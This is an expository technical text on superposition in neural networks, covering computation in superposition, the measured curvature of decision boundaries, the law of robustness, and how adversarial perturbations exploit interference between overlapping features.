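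For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons this requires grows only as a power of log n. If the input features are also in superposition, it grows roughly as √n. Both growth rates describe very large n. Shi and colleagues note that the logarithm is raised to the eighth power, which for a million features is about 25 billion, so the formula is of little use for networks of realistic size.

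Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction. Suppose a single network design must be able to compute any ordered list of q pairs by changing only its weights. Specifying such a list takes on the order of q log q bits. A layer with m neurons has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least on the order of q log q. So m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m new features. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 1.4 million if the unknown constant is set to 1 and the logarithm is base 2. They also gave a construction that nearly reaches the limit.

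A layer can store far more features than it can compute, since the number it can hold grows exponentially with m. The all-pairs construction seems to beat Adler and Shavit's limit if we count only its outputs, but it computes one fixed function, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

### Errors that build up over layers

Approximate answers are a problem when another layer has to use them. A flat boundary may separate every input with a feature from every input without it, yet leave too small a margin for a later layer to use. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable in this way while no further layer of ReLU neurons makes their "and" or their "or" linearly separable. They therefore require each reading to be within a fixed error of 0 or 1.

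Even then, errors pass from each layer to the next and can grow exponentially over many layers. Rounding prevents this. For a single feature, 2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75) equals 0 for any reading up to 0.25 and 1 for any reading of 0.75 or more. Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with correction layers that shrink the interference in all the features at once. According to their proof sketch, a network can then imitate a logical circuit with n gates per layer using roughly n^(2/3) neurons per layer, for almost all sparse inputs. Adler and Shavit's construction recovers the exact answers, so errors don't build up, but its basic form allows only two active features.

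If real models compute this way, they should generally absorb small disturbances but be more sensitive to changes along feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this in six language models. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the model changed by more than a set amount. They compared these angles for directions representing single concepts, such as gender or wealth, and for mixtures of two concepts.

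They summarised the result as an exponent, p. When p is 2, the model responds only to a weighted overall size of the disturbance, which can single out at most m directions. A larger p means mixtures have less effect than single concepts. Concept directions gave a p of about 2.3, while random directions gave about 2. If a model is equally sensitive to two concepts, a p of 2.3 means an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a disturbance along either concept alone to have the same effect. The difference is small but consistent across models. The evidence is indirect because nobody knows whether the concept directions are the models' own features.

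### Do trained toy models compute in superposition?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have an example of training succeeding. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute ReLU(x_i) for 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. Its error was lower than that of a network computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest.

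Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network wrote its inputs along random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so a connection that bypassed the neurons carried a little of each input into the other outputs. Correcting for this lowered the error. In effect, the neurons were learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the inputs linearly. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network already trained with M also lost the advantage as soon as training continued without it. They could not fully explain how the trained network worked, but the experiments leave little reason to think it computed 100 functions.

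Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them. With squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the others.

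Loss functions with higher exponents favour spreading error across functions. An error of e on each of two functions gives a lower squared loss than an error of 1 on one and none on the other only if e is below 0.71. With a fourth-power loss, e only has to be below 0.84.

The learned solution resembles the construction of Hänni and colleagues. Each input activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activity pattern onto a second input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input's output in every pair they tested. The outputs are too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, because shrinking them also reduces the interference.

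Training can thus produce computation in superposition, at least in one small network with an unusual loss. Language models train on a different loss and far more complicated functions, so this result doesn't establish whether they also compute in superposition. Probes are unlikely to settle the question either, because Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already lets a linear readout recover the "and" of every pair of sparse features. Finding such a readout in a trained model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

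### A curve that ends in a flat boundary

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a large model can rearrange a quantity until a flat boundary is enough. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts when a line will end in text with a fixed line width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" still fits, but "aluminum", with the space before it, does not. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to keep count of the characters, compare the count with the line width, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

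Gurnee and colleagues averaged the early activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would take only one, but neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the activations became very long. The curve is a compromise between these two arrangements, and it causes a form of interference. Nearby counts have similar vectors, those farther apart overlap negatively, and those farther apart still overlap positively again.

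Bending the curve also makes some boundaries simpler. Selecting the counts from 35 to 55 takes two cuts if the counts lie on a straight line, but on a suitable curve one flat cut can separate them from the counts on both sides, just as a line can cut off neighbouring corners of the pentagon. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to one range of counts, with two or three active at a time.

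Attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, then compare the count with the line width. Some rotate one curve to line it up with the other at a small offset, and they respond most strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give a finer estimate of the remaining space. About 90% of the way through the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular sets of directions. A single flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

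On real text, a flat boundary in three dimensions predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. Some of the error comes from the model's prediction of the next word. Replacing the part of an early activation that encodes the count changed whether the model predicted a line break, which supports the explanation. The study is weaker evidence about superposition in general because it covers only one family of related quantities. The count is also active on nearly every token of such text, while packing works best for features that are rarely active.

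T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights and found smooth, ordered curves in several Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, but a much less orderly one in GPT-2. Size alone did not explain the difference. Where a line should end, Pythia-410m predicted a break 64% of the time, compared with 20% for the larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech did not test whether a flat boundary separates the two cases late in these models, so the evidence for that step comes only from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

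## The measured shape of decision boundaries in input space

A boundary that is flat near the end of a network can be curved in input space, because the encoder is non-linear. Nobody can draw that curved surface, since even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Researchers instead study the boundary near individual images and measure how far away it is in different directions and how sharply it bends.

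### Measuring distance and curvature

The path to the nearest boundary point is the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Researchers find it with an adversarial attack, a search method for producing adversarial examples. Paiton and colleagues look for a change δ to the image x that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + β‖δ‖

L is the classification loss for the correct class, which grows as the network becomes less confident in that class, and β sets the penalty on the length of δ. The network must misclassify x + δ, and the pixel values must stay in their valid range. After finding one such δ, the search starts again, allowing only directions perpendicular to those already found. This gives a list of directions, starting with the one in which the boundary is closest. A search can miss a closer point, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

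If the boundary were a single flat surface, an exact search would find only one direction, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest path runs parallel to the surface. With ten classes, the correct class has a boundary with each of the other nine, so the search would find at most nine directions if all nine boundaries were flat, and finding more means that at least one of them is curved.

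To measure the bending, take a point on the boundary and the line perpendicular to the surface there, called the normal. A small step along the surface tilts the normal. The shape operator is the matrix that converts each step into the resulting tilt, and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. Write F for the score gap z_c − z_d as a function of the input, where c is the correct class. For a step of length one in a direction v along the surface, the curvature is

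−vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

Here ∇F is the gradient of F, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the minus sign makes curvature positive where the boundary wraps around the image. A sphere of radius r centred on the image has a curvature of 1/r in every direction. Because the formula divides by ‖∇F‖, the boundary is flatter when the score gap changes more steeply, given the same second derivatives.

Paiton and colleagues also report that two earlier formulas give incorrect results on spheres. The formula of Poole and colleagues has a small error. On a sphere of radius r, its average error is always 1/r divided by the number of dimensions, because it counts an extra curvature of zero along the normal. The other formula omits a step that scales the gradient to length one. Its errors are much larger than those of the first formula on spheres of radius 1 and 10, but smaller on spheres of radius 0.1.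 The omission only affects how the formula treats the normal direction, so it could not make a surface that bends in most directions look mostly flat.

The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero inside each piece and undefined where two pieces meet. Any reported curvature therefore describes a smoothed version of the boundary. On a polygon with 100 equal sides, for example, comparing the normals at two points several sides apart gives roughly the curvature of a circle, but comparing the normals at points much closer together usually gives zero. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring curvature in networks trained with ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU.

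### Early evidence of mostly flat boundaries

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks, LeNet and NiN. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, so the boundary bent noticeably in only a few directions, with more negative curvature than positive.

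Many of the strongly curved directions were the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues estimated these shared directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary also curved along them near other images. The 200 most important directions span a subspace with 6.5% of the 3,072 input dimensions. A random change to an image had a component in this subspace about 0.25 times its length, as expected for a subspace of that size. The ratio was 0.60 to 0.64 for adversarial changes and only about 0.10 for the difference between two random images. LeNet was also much more sensitive to noise inside the subspace than outside it.

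Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, moved images along these directions and recorded the class scores. Directions of strong positive curvature pushed many kinds of images into one class, so that a deer with faint diamond stripes was classified as a frog. Directions of strong negative curvature pushed images out of a class, and flat directions had little effect. The networks also relied on the curved directions for their ordinary accuracy, and Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing the responses to them would reduce that accuracy.

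Flatness also helps explain why random noise is far less harmful than an adversarial change of the same size. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how the boundary looks distant in most random two-dimensional slices through an image but can be very close in slices along adversarial directions. If a flat boundary is at distance r, a direction at an angle θ to the normal reaches it after r/cos θ, and in d dimensions the cosine for a random direction is typically about 1/√d. For CIFAR-10, a random direction that reaches the boundary therefore usually meets it more than 50 times as far away as the nearest boundary point.

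The class regions seem to be connected. Fawzi and colleagues took pairs of inputs that an ImageNet classifier placed in the same class and looked for a path between them that stayed in that class. They found one for all 1,000 pairs in each of three tests, even when one of the inputs was an adversarial example or altered random noise. But the regions are not convex. A straight line between two images of a class stayed inside the region about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more images usually fell outside. In the last layer's feature space every such mixture would stay inside, so the non-convexity must come from the encoder.

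### A closer look at trained networks

Paiton and colleagues measured boundaries in far more detail. They used two image networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. For each network, they used one version with standard training on CIFAR-10 and one with adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to adversarial examples by training it on them. For each of 100 test images, ten from every class, they found 50 perpendicular directions that led to a boundary.

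The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given distance along the first and tenth directions. The counts are calculated from accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for a standard and an adversarially trained network. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.25, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel value by about one brightness level out of the usual 256.

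| Distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The boundary also stayed close between these directions. Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random combinations of the directions in each subspace and searched for the boundary along each one. As they added dimensions, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly but less than proportionally, mostly over the first few. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either. The measurements leave out boundary points that would require impossible pixel values. For the standard network, this removed up to 60% of the sampled directions in some subspaces,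 and the omitted distances are probably among the longest.

In these results, the boundary stays close throughout a subspace of 50 dimensions and its distance changes gradually, which contradicts two older ideas about adversarial examples. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets, too rare to appear in test data but close to almost every image. Yu and colleagues later attributed them to sharp protrusions of the boundary.

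Flat boundaries alone cannot explain the result either, since nine of them could supply only nine directions. The boundaries must bend somewhat around the images. This is compatible with the mostly flat surfaces that Fawzi and colleagues found, because 50 directions are fewer than 2% of the total.

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues examined 50 images and ten directions per image in the ResNet-50 networks. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, and the boundary bent more strongly within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. In the standard network, average curvature near the images tended to be negative, as in the earlier study. This may be partly because curvature was measured at the boundary point nearest each image. If the boundary wrapped around the image more tightly than a sphere centered on the image and passing through that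 point, it would come closer to the image somewhere else. This limits how positive the curvature can be at the nearest point, but not how negative.

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. It also made the nearby rival classes more varied for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 and six in the WideResNet. Changing the architecture had little effect by comparison. The two standard networks had similar boundary distances despite their different sizes and accuracies, though the adversarially trained WideResNet had somewhat larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

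The finding that training matters more than architecture is based on two related architectures and one training run for each CIFAR-10 network. The curvature comparison for the WideResNet used only ten images. Results on MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits, were broadly similar, but the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, partly because many pixels in these images are already at the limit of their range.

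### Boundary volume

Curvature describes a boundary at one point, while volume measures how much boundary a region contains. A boundary in n-dimensional space has n − 1 dimensions, and its volume is the equivalent of a surface's area. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, treat a larger volume as a sign of a more complex classifier.

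They estimate it by thickening the boundary. If A is the boundary's volume, then the set of points within a small distance ε of it has a volume of about

2εA

This is the first term of a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. The later terms depend on curvature and become negligible as ε shrinks. To estimate the thickened volume, Burfitt and colleagues pick 100,000 random points in a region and use a fast one-step attack to count how many have a boundary within ε. The attack misses some boundary points, so the estimate tends to be low, but its sampling error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions.

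They applied the method to small networks trained on three image datasets with different rates of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training to reduce overfitting. In convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the volume near the training data was lowest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy, while the volume between classes tended to rise with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the dropout rate that gave them the best accuracy also gave the largest volume between classes.

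The abstract's statement that volume is inversely proportional to accuracy therefore fits only part of the evidence. A large volume also doesn't imply a rough boundary, because many separate flat boundaries can have the same total volume as one crumpled surface. A classifier with many classes could have a large boundary volume without any sharp bends.

### Explanations that do not need superposition

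Several theories explain why boundaries lie close to images without mentioning overlapping features. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) start with a flat boundary between two classes. They compare it with the boundary that lies halfway between the average images of the classes, perpendicular to the line joining them. They measure the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples essentially by the angle between the two boundaries.

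A boundary can tilt a long way with little effect on accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the data barely varies. Tanay and Griffin give an example where the data's spread in one direction is a thousandth of its spread in another. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data. But an image with no component in the low-variance direction ends up about 6.3 times closer to the boundary, because its distance is proportional to the cosine of the tilt, and a small change in that direction is then enough to move it across.

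In their experiments with linear classifiers, weaker regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) led to more tilt. They also constructed a problem with 10,000-pixel images where tilting does not occur. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise, and the shortest way to change its answer is to turn the black half white, which changes the image's true class. High dimension and a flat boundary are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and its extension to deep networks is an analogy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

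*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a curved version of this picture. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within input space. According to the model, training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary that put each training image on the correct side. An adversarial change moves the image a short distance off the manifold and across the boundary, which would explain why the change looks like noise instead of the other class.

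Small networks trained on data in two and three dimensions visibly went through both phases. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance to the boundary fell quickly at first and then fluctuated. Shamir and colleagues also approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Attacks confined to this manifold required changes 3.6 to 6.2 times as long as unrestricted attacks did, while attacks that had to leave it required changes only 1–3% longer than unrestricted attacks.

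This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because confining an attack to any random k of n dimensions lengthens it by a factor of about √(n/k) if the classifier is roughly linear nearby. The MNIST autoencoder used 16 of 784 dimensions, which gives an expected factor of 7.0, and the measured factor was 3.6. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder used 128 of 3,072, which gives 4.9, and the measured factor was 6.2. The ImageNet autoencoder used 3,584 of 150,528, which gives 6.5, and the measured factor was 5.7. CIFAR-10 is therefore the only dataset on which the attacks avoided the manifold more than expected by chance.

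Shamir and colleagues also use the dimpled manifold model to predict that adversarial training deepens the dimples, which forces the boundary to make sharper turns. The greater distances that Paiton and colleagues measured are consistent with deeper dimples, but the flatter boundaries they found are evidence against sharper turns, at least at the points where they measured curvature.

### The law of robustness

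A third explanation concerns the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a function f fitted to N examples, each with d input numbers and a label between −1 and 1. Its Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), is the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. If f has P parameters and fits the data better than the noise in the labels should allow, then with high probability

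Lip(f) ≥ C (ε/σ) √(Nd/P)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, the average squared error of the fit is at most σ² − ε, and C hides constants and logarithms. With as many parameters as examples, the square root equals √d, or about 55 for images the size of those in CIFAR-10. Bringing it down to 1 takes d times as many parameters.

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the labels must contain some noise. Second, the parameters must not be enormous, and small changes to them must change f only slightly. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on nearly all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The inputs can also come from a mixture of distributions that each have it.

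The proof relies on isoperimetry, which makes a function with a small Lipschitz constant nearly constant on most inputs. Such a function is unlikely to match random labels. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of fitting all N examples is at most about exp(−Nd/L²). A model with P parameters can produce roughly exp(P) meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithms, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(P − Nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least about √(Nd/P). Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is nearly the best possible. Placing one smooth bump around each training point fits the data with a bounded Lipschitz constant and uses N(d + 1) parameters.

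Their estimate for real data is openly speculative because it depends on a guess about how many dimensions images effectively have. For ImageNet, the estimate is at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest networks trained for robustness on that task had about a billion. The assumption about the inputs also matters a great deal, since *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general distributions a number of parameters proportional to N may be enough. The main theorem uses squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension to common classification losses.

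A bound on the Lipschitz constant constrains a function's slope but not the curvature of its decision boundary. A steep linear function, for example, has a flat boundary. The steepest point of a function may also be far from any image. The law therefore implies that small models that fit noisy data must be sensitive somewhere, but it does not determine the shape of their boundaries.

### Does superposition predict the measured shape?

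When features overlap, those irrelevant to two classes still shift the gap between the classes' scores. The normal to the boundary in input space then includes the pixel patterns that activate those features, so it is oblique to any change a person would recognise as turning one class into the other. Superposition thus predicts many nearby, almost flat boundaries with oblique normals. It also predicts that different images will share some sensitive directions, because the overlaps are built into the weights.

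The measurements fit both this description and other theories. Boundary tilting produces close, flat boundaries with oblique normals even when no features overlap. The dimpled manifold model also places boundaries near the images, and Jetley and colleagues explain the shared directions as the ones that networks use to classify. The flattening under adversarial training would fit superposition if such training reduces interference, but it would fit a reduction in tilt equally well.

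The CIFAR-10 networks are also a difficult case for testing the role of superposition. ResNet-50 has far more dimensions in its last hidden layer than CIFAR-10 has classes, so its class vectors don't have to overlap. Yet after standard training, its boundaries are very close to the images. If superposition is responsible, the overlap must be among inner features, which are much harder to identify than class vectors.

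None of these boundary studies measured how strongly the networks' features overlap, so they provide no direct evidence on whether superposition makes boundaries in input space more or less curved. Elhage and colleagues compared the number of features per dimension with vulnerability to adversarial examples, but they used toy models and did not measure curvature.

An experiment could keep the network's size fixed and vary how sparse the features are in the training data, since sparser features encourage superposition. Measuring feature overlap, boundary distance and curvature in each network would then show whether the three change together. Comparing wide and narrow networks would not separate the effect of superposition from that of size, because a narrower layer has fewer parameters as well as less room for features, and the law of robustness also predicts greater sensitivity in smaller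 models.

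## How small input changes exploit interference

Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active and their overlaps have mixed signs, so their effects mostly cancel. An attacker can choose a small input change that makes every overlap push a feature's reading in the same direction.

### Random and worst-case changes

Let V be the matrix whose columns are n feature directions of length one in m dimensions. Suppose they form a tight frame, the evenly spread arrangement that the toy models tend to find:

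VVᵀ = (n/m) I

Here I is the identity matrix. The constant must be n/m because the m diagonal entries of VVᵀ are equal and sum to n, the total squared length of the directions. According to *Uniform tight frames as optimal signals* (2020), such frames exist whenever n is at least m.

Now change the feature strengths by a list δ of n numbers with length ε. The activation moves by Vδ, so the reading of feature j, which is v_j · h, moves by

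v_j · Vδ = (Vᵀv_j) · δ

The vector Vᵀv_j contains each feature's overlap with feature j, including a 1 for feature j itself. Its squared length is v_jᵀVVᵀv_j = n/m.

If δ points in a random direction, its dot product with a fixed list of n numbers is typically the product of their lengths divided by √n. The reading then shifts by about

ε√(n/m) / √n = ε/√m

If δ is parallel to Vᵀv_j, the shift is the product of their lengths, ε√(n/m). For n = 100 features in m = 20 dimensions, a random change shifts the reading by about 0.22ε and an aligned one by 2.24ε. Adding features to the same 20 dimensions increases the aligned shift but not the random one, so a network that is robust to random noise may still be easy to attack.

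Superposition is not responsible for the whole gap. The factor of about √d between random and adversarial changes, described earlier for flat boundaries, arises in any linear classifier with d inputs, as *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extends the analysis to non-linear classifiers whose boundaries are not too curved. Superposition adds the factor √(n/m), and it lets an attacker reach feature j through other features. An attacker who leaves feature j alone can still shift its reading by

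ε√(n/m − 1)

This is 2ε in the example, and it would be zero if the directions were perpendicular.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and the overlaps are all about 0.2 in size. The attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, raising those that overlap positively with feature j and lowering the rest. The reading of feature j rises by 1, as if the feature were fully present. A random change of the same length would typically shift it by about 0.1, which a modest negative bias could remove.

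Arranging the feature vectors better cannot remove this weakness. As in the proof of the Welch bound, all the squared overlaps add up to at least n²/m, so the average squared length of the lists Vᵀv_j is at least n/m for any arrangement of unit vectors. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) cites a theorem that only tight frames reach this minimum. An arrangement that protects some features better than a tight frame does must therefore expose others more.

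The calculation assumes that the attacker can change all n features independently, both up and down. An attacker who can change only ten of the other features, chosen at random, can shift the reading by about 0.64ε instead of 2ε. This case resembles the semi-random noise that Fawzi analyses, where the attacker picks the worst change within a random subspace. If features can only increase from zero, roughly half of the overlaps help the attacker, and the limit is about 1.4ε. Real attackers change pixels, and the encoder determines which features those pixels can move and by how much, so the formula does not measure how vulnerable an image classifier is.

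### Attacks on networks that store features

The idea that superposition could cause adversarial examples goes back to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Without superposition, the network's output for a feature depends on that feature alone. Superposition adds small weights on other features, which an attacker can exploit to change the output.

To test this, they allowed changes of up to 10% of the average input length. They first searched for attacks by following the gradient, but when features were very sparse, the output ReLUs were zero 99% of the time, so the gradient often gave no direction. This alone can make a network look robust, a problem known as gradient masking. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly, a change parallel to that feature's row of WᵀW, and kept the one that did the most damage. This is the aligned change from the derivation above,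 except that the trained directions need not have length one.

Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. These networks don't classify inputs, so vulnerability here means extra reconstruction error rather than a wrong label.

More training data would not necessarily help. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best network for unlimited sparse data still uses superposition. Training minimizes average error, and sparse data rarely contains the combinations an attacker would choose. When the researchers trained networks on attacks against randomly chosen features, superposition decreased, but eliminating it took attack vectors 80% as long as the input vectors. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

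Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), using 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models in which the chance of a feature being active ranged from 100% down to 10%. Their main attack added a little noise to the input to avoid gradient masking, then took a single step along the gradient, again 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed antipodal pairs.

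Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but they suggest that some patterns of overlap are safer than others. The tight-frame formula cannot explain the dip, because √(n/m) is the same for every tight frame with two features per dimension. The formula leaves out the ReLUs and biases, which also affect how well a single gradient step works. When Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with the calculated attacks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at about 0.99. A correlation that high makes a large dip unlikely under those attacks, so the dip may depend partly on the attack.

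This experiment varied superposition by changing the sparsity of the data, so the inputs changed too. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make attacks harder because fewer ReLUs are active, and that the true effect of superposition is therefore probably larger than the measured effect.

They also tested the opposite direction by training new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary models. In one comparison, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the adversarially trained one. An attack on the ordinary model activated many overlapping features at once, while the adversarially trained model's features responded similarly to clean and attacked inputs.

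The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. This is hard to interpret because that number, ‖W‖²/m, falls whenever the feature vectors get shorter. Adversarial training could lower it by shortening every vector, which makes the outputs less sensitive, without changing the angles between features. Gorton and Lewis's pictures of the overlaps fit this possibility to some extent, since pairs of ordinary and robust models trained at the same sparsity had very similar arrangements.

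### A classifier whose true class is known

When an attack alters a photograph, people have to judge whether the true class has changed. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. The input is a list of numbers divided into K groups of equal size, one for each class, and the true class is the one whose group has the largest sum. Each number is evidence for its class, and anyone can recalculate the true class after any change.

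The network compresses the input to m numbers and computes K scores from them:

h = W_e x and z = W_d h

Neither step has a ReLU or a bias. Column i of W_e is the direction v_i along which input i enters the feature space, and row c of W_d is the class vector w_c. After training, the inputs that belong to one class have roughly the same direction, and so does their class vector.

Suppose an attacker wants to turn source class s into target class t. A change δ to the input raises the gap z_t − z_s by

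(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = [W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)] · δ

For a δ of fixed length, this dot product is largest when δ points in the same direction as W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s), so the best change to each input i is proportional to v_i · (w_t − w_s).

The pentagon illustrates such an attack with five classes that have one input each. Its directions serve as both the input directions and the class vectors. The input initially contains only evidence for class 1, at strength 1. The table gives the smallest change that makes classes 1 and 2 tie.

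| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.138 | 0.862 | 1 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.138 | 0.138 | 0.309 | 0.655 |
| 3 | 0 | +0.224 | 0.224 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.224 | −0.224 | 0.309 | −0.25 |

The change has a length of 0.37, and a slightly longer step in the same direction makes the network choose class 2. Under the task's rule, class 1 is still the right answer by a wide margin. The largest changes are to the evidence for classes 3 and 5, not the evidence for class 1 or class 2. Class 3 lies next to class 2 and far from class 1, so adding evidence for class 3 favours class 2. Removing evidence for class 5 has the same effect. If evidence cannot be negative, the attacker leaves class 5 alone and needs a change of length 0.47.

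With five perpendicular directions, the best change would only lower the evidence for class 1 and raise the evidence for class 2. The two would tie at 0.5, after a change of length 0.71, and the true classes would tie at the same point. No attack of any size could make this network misclassify an input, because its scores are the sums that define the true class.

### Testing the prediction

To test whether attacks match the formula, Stevinson and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss and shortens the total change whenever it exceeds a limit. They compared the successful attacks with the calculated best change using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes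 in 30 dimensions. For random changes, it was about zero.

The figures for the two larger networks stayed the same when the researchers added a bias and a ReLU to the output. Attacks that do not use the network's gradient matched less closely. One of these attacks, SPSA, estimates the gradient from small trial changes and scored 0.86 and 0.79 on the two larger networks.

Close agreement is not strong evidence about superposition, though. In a linear network, the gradient of the score gap is W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s) at every input, so a gradient search should find roughly this direction whether or not the classes overlap. Changing the overlap and checking whether attacks still succeed is a more informative test.

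When m equalled K, training gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any attack size they tried. In another test, they forced one class to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between two of the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

The inputs an attack changes depend on how the class directions are arranged, not just on the number of dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* gives an example with three classes in a plane, where the first two have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the third direction lies halfway between them, it overlaps both equally, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the third class's input unchanged. The attack changes that input more than either of the other two if the third direction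 is (1, −1)/√2 instead.

Overlap can be harmless. The three spokes at 120 degrees put three classes in two dimensions, so they are in superposition. But each class overlaps the other two equally, so the difference between any two scores is exactly 1.5 times the difference in evidence. This network would always be right, and no attack could fool it. The same is true of any regular simplex if the class vectors and input directions match. An attacker needs a feature that overlaps the source and target classes by different amounts. Once K exceeds m + 1, at least one class must overlap two others by different amounts.

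### Why an attack on one network can fool another

Adversarial examples often transfer: an attack designed for one network also fools a separately trained one. This may be because, in the formula, the best attack depends only on the dot products between input directions and class vectors, which stay the same when both sets are rotated together. Stevinson and colleagues use this to prove that two networks whose geometries differ only by a rotation (or reflection) have the same best attacks, even if their individual neurons look nothing alike.

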